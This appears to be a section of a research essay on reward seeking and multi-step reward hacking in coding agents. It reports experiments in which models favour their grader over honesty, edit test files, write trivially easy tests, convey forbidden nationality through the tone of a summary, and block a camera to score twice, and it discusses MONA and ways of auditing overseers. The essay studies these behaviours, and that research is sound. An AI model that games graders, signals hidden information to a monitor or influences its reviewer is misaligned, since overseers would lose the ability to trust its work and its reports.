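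Redwood sees some benefit in long-delayed measurements. A fitness-seeking model works only on what someone will measure, so adding later measurements gives developers more control over what it works on and could improve its code in ways that take months to show. But Redwood advises against making these measurements the larger part of the incentive. A model that responds to distant rewards may also respond to those offered by someone other than the developer, and a model that successfully gamed a long-term measurement could do more damage before anyone noticed.

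These arguments are about future models, and Redwood calls its analysis speculative. They depend on the assumption that training can produce a model with a fairly general aim of scoring well, and experiments can test this assumption.

### An experiment on reward-seeking

Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, ran such an experiment with OpenAI and published it in July 2026. Højmark and colleagues call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it forms an idea of its grader, the process that scores its work, and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. This differs from reward hacking, since a model can skip difficult tests out of habit, without any idea of a grader, and a reward-seeking model may do honest work as long as it believes honest work scores best.

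The difficulty is that a model serving its users and a model serving its grader behave identically whenever the two want the same thing. The researchers therefore gave models false beliefs that set the two against each other. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and style guides, in which the grader prefers one option and another authority prefers the opposite. A second copy read documents with the preferences swapped. Writing $f$ for one of the two options, $G$ for the grader and $D$ for the other authority, the measure is

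$$\text{gap} = R(G \text{ prefers } f,\ D \text{ prefers not } f) - R(G \text{ prefers not } f,\ D \text{ prefers } f)$$

where $R$ is how often the copy chooses $f$. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. The documents described only what each party prefers, never how an AI behaves, so that the model could not simply copy an example.

To check the method, the team trained three versions of an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, each to please a different party: users, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the gaps matched the party each version was trained to please every time. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training of that version and to the original model's tendency to favour the grader.

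They then tested four checkpoints from OpenAI's training of o3, all taken before any safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, the gap in the grader's favour on neutral choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks, grew from the early checkpoints to the late ones. Gaps between the other authorities changed comparatively little. The growth was clear on some sets of tasks and uncertain on others, including a set of more realistic programming exercises.

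The most telling test measured honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to finish its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Documents in which the grader rewards finishing and leadership wants honesty | Documents with the preferences swapped | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

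A second test, in which the model could falsify a regulatory report, showed the same pattern. Training that rewards cheating also increased the gap. Redwood Research supplied two models that it had trained on coding tasks until they learned to edit the test files. The average gap on one style choice rose from 33 points to 86 in the model built on gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 points to 15 in the one built on Kimi K2.5.

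### What the experiment implies for delayed reward

The results are the strongest evidence for the fourth step of Christiano's argument. If a model's honesty depends on what it believes the grader rewards, a penalty for hidden faults may change only that belief. In that case, the agent that wrote the payment client would learn only that somebody counts complaints for 90 days. Højmark and colleagues make this point about alignment training in general, citing preliminary evidence that such training carried over less well to new situations when a model was more aware of its graders.

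The experiment did not vary how long after an action the reward arrived, so it can't show whether delay lengthens a model's aims. Most of the tasks were short and simple, and the upward trend comes from a single training run. The method also doesn't distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to protect some other goal. Only the second would have a reason to plan past the end of grading, which is when the goals beyond the episode that Carlsmith describes would matter.

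The same method could test the missing step, whether a coding agent takes the grading period into account when it writes code. Two copies of an agent would read documents that differ only in when grading ends, either an hour or 90 days after the merge. Both would then write the payment client many times. If the grading period affected the agent's choices, the copy that expected an hour would more often leave faults that surface in week 5, and the copy that expected 90 days would leave fewer faults or ones that surface later. An agent acting from habit would write much the same code in both cases.

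A difference between the copies would show that an agent's aims lengthen to match the period the reward covers, and developers could still shorten those aims by shortening that period. To show that an aim extends beyond the period, researchers would have to find an agent that gives up a higher score within the 90 days to gain something afterwards.

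## Judging future effects in advance instead of rewarding outcomes

A reward that counts complaints, whether for an hour or for 90 days, depends on what happens after the agent has finished. A trainer could instead keep later events out of the reward and have an overseer (a person or a model) estimate, when the agent acts, how useful the action will be later. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind developed this idea in *MONA* (2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The agent is trained on each step using only that step's reward, which includes the overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be later.

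MONA is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which one action sets up a later one and neither would earn the reward alone. For example, an agent might weaken a shared test helper in one task and then pass the next task because of it. MONA tries to remove the incentive for such tricks, so that nobody has to detect them. Changing the reward after noticing a trick doesn't stop the tricks that nobody notices, and closing known loopholes in advance has a similar limit. The Qwen Team reports in *The Verification Horizon* that it removed known leaks from its training tasks, but that improving agents may still find shortcuts nobody anticipated.

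### The two objectives

Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action $a_i$ that maximises the reward now plus the expected later rewards:

$$\max_{a_i}\; r(s_i,a_i)+\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T}\gamma^{\,j-i}\,r(s_j,a_j)\right]$$

Here $s_i$ is the state of the work at step $i$, and a step ends whenever the agent gets a reward or a response it could react to. MONA replaces the sum over later steps with an estimate:

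$$\max_{a_i}\; r^{I}(s_i,a_i)+r^{A}(s_i,a_i)$$

$r^{I}$ is the immediate reward, and the approval $r^{A}$ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help the rest of the work.

To account for problems that arise after the patch, a trainer can extend the coding agent's episode to include them, as in the return $G'$ for the payment client, or leave the episode unchanged and add an approval term at the end.

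Suppose a reviewer reads the careless payment client and estimates the future harm from the empty result at 0.4. That patch receives a reward of 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 on the day the agent finishes it, and a sound patch receives 1. If the reviewer overlooks the discarded error, both patches receive 1, and the careless patch keeps that reward even after the double charge in week 5 and the outage in week 9.

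The overseer can use a hand-written rule, human ratings or a model that judges each step. Because training need not happen live, it can even run a whole research project to evaluate one action. But it must not look at what the action led to.

### What the theorem covers

Farquhar's team states the difference between the two objectives as a theorem about control incentives. An agent has a control incentive over something if it could get more reward by controlling that thing directly. When an ordinary agent chooses an action, it has a control incentive over every later state and reward, while a MONA agent has one only over the immediate state, the immediate reward and the approval.

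To prove this, the researchers draw a diagram with an arrow from each thing to whatever it influences. A control incentive exists only for things on a path from the action to a reward that counts in the objective. Under ordinary training, the action influences the next state, and each state influences the one after it and leads to a reward that counts. Under MONA the later rewards don't count, so no such path runs through the later states.

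This training gives the agent no incentive to arrange events in week 9, but it does give it an incentive to influence the reviewer, for instance with a confident comment about how safe the retry loop is. The theorem also covers only what training rewards, so a model could still carry out a multi-step hack by accident or because of a habit it already had.

### Tests that are correct but too easy

One experiment trained Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash to write short Python functions. The model first wrote ten tests for a problem, and a frozen copy of Gemini scored each test for validity and correctness but did not score how much of the problem the tests covered. The model then wrote the function, and its reward was the share of its own tests that the function passed, minus 0.002 for every character of code. The test-writing score had a tenth of the weight of the code score.

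Both training methods used exactly these rewards. The only difference was whether the code reward also trained the test-writing step.

After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent had learned to write easy tests. When the problem was to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times with an already sorted list, and its function returned the list unchanged. The tests were correct, so they scored well. Leaving out the sort also made the code eight characters shorter, which raised the reward by 0.016. Later in training, the agent mostly repeated one test and returned a constant. The MONA agent wrote a function that sorted the list.

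Over ten training runs with each method, ordinary training reached a higher measured reward than MONA but did worse on held-out tests. The MONA agents also tried writing easy tests, but training didn't reinforce this because the reward for the later code wasn't applied to the step in which they wrote the tests.

The researchers built the task to make this trick possible, and told the model that it was a "bad programmer" so that training had something to improve. They believe the instruction affected learning in subtle ways. Without it, Gemini still learned the trick under ordinary training but had nothing new to learn under MONA, because it could already solve the problems.

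### When a frozen model supplies the foresight

In a second experiment, which is directly relevant to follow-on tasks, the model first summarised a loan application without revealing the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan from the summary alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that the "right" decision matched nationality every time but matched the applicant's finances only 70% of the time. With +1 for a match and −1 for a miss, an agent that ignored nationality could average a reward of at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

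With ordinary training, the agent exceeded that limit. It never mentioned nationality, but it described the same finances more negatively for English applicants, who should be rejected according to the data, and then based its decision on the tone. The MONA agent stayed at about 0.4.

The researchers then changed only the source of the approval. They gave the summary to a frozen model, let it make the loan decision, and used the score of that decision as the approval instead of a model's rating of the summary. Training still covered one step at a time. The agent again learned to convey nationality through tone, and the frozen model's decisions changed with the tone. When the researchers swapped the nationality in otherwise identical applications, the decisions changed accordingly. Multi-step reward hacking had returned, although the agent never learned from its own later steps.

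The frozen model was never trained to read such signals, and a separate check suggests that it didn't need to be. The researchers gave a frozen Gemini model summaries from different points in the ordinary training run. Early on, it did not do much worse with them than the agent itself, so the first version of the trick relied on how an untrained model reacts to a negative summary. The agent's lead grew later, as it learned to read its own hints better. Freezing the second model therefore prevents it from learning to cooperate, but an agent can still learn to exploit its predictable reactions.

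### Frozen successors in coding

The follow-on reward has the same structure when the successor is a frozen model. Farquhar and colleagues rank six ways of producing approval from most to least expected protection against multi-step hacking. The coding equivalents in the table are approximate.

| Source of the approval | Equivalent for a coding agent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer predicts how it would finish the work itself | A maintainer judges whether the patch would help her build the next feature | Rejects plans she could not carry out |
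| Overseer predicts how useful the action is if the agent continues | A reviewer estimates future upkeep from the patch | Misses what the reviewer can't foresee |
| A stronger predictor makes the estimate | A risk score such as Meta's | May predict a high reward without noticing that a hack produces it |
| Overseer finishes the work in a simulation | An engineer attempts the follow-on tasks | The agent can nudge the engineer |
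| The AI finishes the work in a simulation | A copy of the agent attempts the follow-on tasks | Most of the protection is gone |
| Overseer watches the real outcome | Reverts, bug reports and incidents set the reward | Same as ordinary reinforcement learning |

The analogy with the loan experiment holds in that a patch conveys more than how its code behaves, because the successor also reads its names, comments and test helpers. An agent could learn to leave a helper that makes later tests pass too easily, or a comment that points to a shortcut, since some leading models already copy cheats they find in a project.

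The analogy may fail because the loan task rewarded the agent for doing what its designers had forbidden, whereas follow-on tests written by developers mostly reward what the code's owner wants. If the agent writes "callers rely on this timeout error" above the retry loop, the comment helps the successor and any engineer who reads it. Influencing the successor does harm only when a wrong solution can pass the follow-on tests or when the help is useful to only one model.

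Passing on a hidden answer is also harder in code. The loan agent had to convey one yes-or-no fact, of the same kind every time. A coding agent doesn't know which request will come next if the trainer draws requests from a large and varied pool.

Nobody appears to have run an equivalent of the loan experiment on code. A trainer could reward an agent's patches based on how well a frozen successor model does when working on the patched code, then have engineers and an unrelated model attempt new tasks on the same code. If only the frozen successor did better, the agent would have learned to write code that suits that model.

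Liang and colleagues got good results from scoring a shopping chatbot on simulated outcomes, which seems to contradict the case for judging effects in advance. But their chatbot's claims could not change the product the customer received, while a patch changes the code for whoever works on it next. Farquhar's team also points out that the chatbot's flattery was single-step hacking. For future systems that outperform people, they prefer approval based on foresight, along with other methods to deal with flattery.

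### An overseer that has to learn

In these experiments the overseer needed only a little foresight, and in the loan and testing tasks a crude rating was enough. A third experiment varied the quality of the foresight. In a small grid world, an agent is supposed to push one block into a hole, after which a camera detects the block and ends the episode. The agent can score twice by first blocking the camera with another block. Adding noise to the approval made the intended behaviour less reliable, but even with a lot of noise the researchers could find a planning horizon at which the agent did well without blocking the camera. Longer horizons generally made the agent more capable but also more likely to block the camera.

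*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) rechecked the original result in this grid world using Google's released data. Agents blocked the camera in 91.5% of cases with ordinary training and in none with MONA. This confirms the published figures but is not an independent rerun of the training.

Heath then replaced the perfect approval, calculated from an ideal agent, with a learned one. Two simple classifiers estimated the probability that a move belonged to intended behaviour and the probability that it belonged to hacking, and the approval was the difference between the two probabilities.

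| Training | Blocks the camera and scores twice | Behaves as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with perfect approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with the best learned approval | 0.0% | 11.9% |

With the learned approval, the agent usually failed to push even one block into the hole. It never hacked, but this is weak evidence of safety, because an agent that can barely push in one block is unlikely to push in two. The run was also very short, at 1,536 training steps compared with about a million in the original, and most configurations ran only once. More training might have produced a capable agent or brought the hacking back. Heath left approval based on simulated outcomes to future work, so this reproduction does not include the frozen-model result.

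### What foresight costs

The hardest part for code is that the overseer has to foresee maintenance problems. A trainer who uses MONA cannot learn directly from faults that nobody foresaw. Even when it could see the failing tests, a judge model could trace only a minority of CodeThread's failures to the earlier change, and predicting them from the patch alone is presumably harder.

Oversight also gets harder as agents write more code. Zhao and colleagues found that the gap between visible and held-out test results grew by 28 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code size. They also found that long-running agents produce more code than developers can review. If an overseer approves a large patch after a quick reading, the approval may reflect little more than how tidy the patch looks.

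MONA also misses good strategies that surprise the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016. Top Go players first took it for a blunder, so an overseer would not have approved it. An unusual data structure that would make the next three features easy could get a low approval for the same reason. However, MONA can do more than copy the overseer. The researchers prove that it does at least as well as an expert if the approval for each action correctly gives the reward that expert would go on to earn after it.

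An agent trained with MONA can still hack its reward in a single step. In the Python task, it could write a function that looks up the expected answers to its tests. Discarding the timeout error in the payment client is also a single decision, and MONA discourages it only if the overseer objects.

How much MONA prevents therefore depends on the size of a step, and its developers advise using the largest unit that an overseer can judge accurately. If a trainer treats a whole coding run as one step, every trick inside the run counts as single-step hacking. *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of software tasks that take agents many hours, found attempts to exploit the grading that took 30 or 40 steps or more. In 15 of the 20 audited tasks, at least one run tried to exploit the grading, and these attempts used 5% to 45% of the tokens that honest work did. No exploit earned a reward. To remove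 the incentive for such tricks, a trainer would need approval at many points within the run.

In 2025, Farquhar's team did not recommend MONA for current systems because it thought developers could handle those systems by looking harder for reward hacking. Results from SWE-Marathon a year later suggest that long, multi-step tricks are no longer a concern only for future systems, although the benchmark's graders withstood them.

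### Whether MONA would lead to fewer bugs

Developers of coding agents may have a commercial reason to accept these drawbacks. In early 2025, Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety research, published a request for proposals, and commenters discussed MONA below it. Rohin Shah, the senior author of the MONA paper, gave the example about code, and his side of the exchange appears in *All of Rohin Shah's Comments + Replies*.

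Shah imagined a coding model that ordinary training had taught to leave out error checks because this made its code run faster. Its developers would have penalised the habit if they had known about it. When errors appeared in production, the developers would blame the difficulty of anticipating everything. A second model, trained with MONA, would not learn the habit, and the developers would notice that its lines of code were "much more rarely implicated in future bugs".

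Fabien Roger's replies were sceptical. He thought the benefit of judging the process was so obvious that developers who saw problems from long-term optimisation would adopt shorter-sighted training anyway. Developers who couldn't see the problems would need strong evidence to adopt MONA. He guessed that the AI systems doing most of a company's safety research would not have problems of this kind that developers couldn't see, and he advised working on other things, such as using weaker models where possible. After Shah's example, he called it "at least plausible" that experiments in realistic settings could persuade developers. Ryan Greenblatt, another participant, doubted that MONA would perform well enough to justify taking resources from other safety work.

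Shah replied that a company that first tried MONA after problems appeared would do it badly, because it would not have learned how to provide good approval. He considered this by far the biggest open question. He thought companies could use MONA in production almost immediately, but saw no point in doing so while simpler methods were good enough.

In his example, MONA helps only if the reward for speed comes in a later step than the one in which the model writes the code, and the overseer either values the check or is indifferent to it. If the reward arrives in the same step, leaving out the check is single-step reward hacking, and training with MONA would reinforce it too.

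A company could test Shah's prediction by training two versions of an agent that differ only in whether later rewards reach earlier steps, then counting how often each version's changes lead to reverts or bug fixes. Reverts are common enough that a few thousand changes from each version should reveal a drop of one fifth in the revert rate. No one in the exchange cited such an experiment.

### Auditing the overseer with late outcomes

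In Shah's example, later bugs are evidence about a finished model and never enter its reward. A trainer could also use them to check the overseer, again without adding them to the reward. When a project merges a change, the overseer would record its estimate of the chance that it will cause trouble, and 90 days later the trainer would compare that estimate with what happened.

Auditing an overseer's predictions against recorded incidents takes far less data than using those incidents as a reward, because the audit judges one overseer instead of ranking individual patches. Suppose the overseer gives each of 1,000 changes a 2% chance of causing an incident. If its predictions are accurate, about 20 incidents should follow, with a standard deviation of 4.4. If 40 follow, the overseer is clearly too optimistic, even though the trainer can't tell from the records which of two attempts at the same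 task was better. At the rate of severe incidents in one part of Meta, the trainer would need closer to 10,000 changes to notice that incidents were twice as common as predicted.

The next step would be to improve the overseer, but this can bring the original problem back. Suppose the trainer fits the overseer to predict bug reports within 30 days. A payment client that raises the timeout error is more likely to draw a bug report in that time than one that hides it, so the overseer would learn to approve code that hides errors. The agent would then be rewarded for hiding the error on the day it wrote the code, even though its reward would not depend on any outcome of its own patch.

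Within one attempt, the agent gains nothing by affecting the later records. Over many rounds, however, the records from one version of the agent shape the overseer that trains the next. Christiano's concern that repeated corrections leave only the faults nobody detects therefore applies here too, though the problem would develop more slowly. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it concerns a single action with a fixed source of approval.

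A safer approach is to have engineers investigate each incident and change the overseer's instructions only when they understand how the code caused the harm. After the outage, they could add that a function should not return an empty result where its callers expect an error. The overseer would then mark down the careless patch for a reason people can check, and it would not learn to penalize visible errors just because they attract complaints. The drawback is that the trainer ignores patterns that predict trouble if nobody can explain them.

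This still leaves faults that nobody traces, and each new instruction gives the agent another rule that it can satisfy without necessarily writing better code. The trainer should therefore set aside some projects whose outcomes never influence the instructions. If, with each new version of the agent, the overseer's estimates become too optimistic on these projects but stay accurate on the rest, the agent is probably learning to satisfy the overseer. Even the records from the set-aside projects contain only the faults that somebody has noticed.
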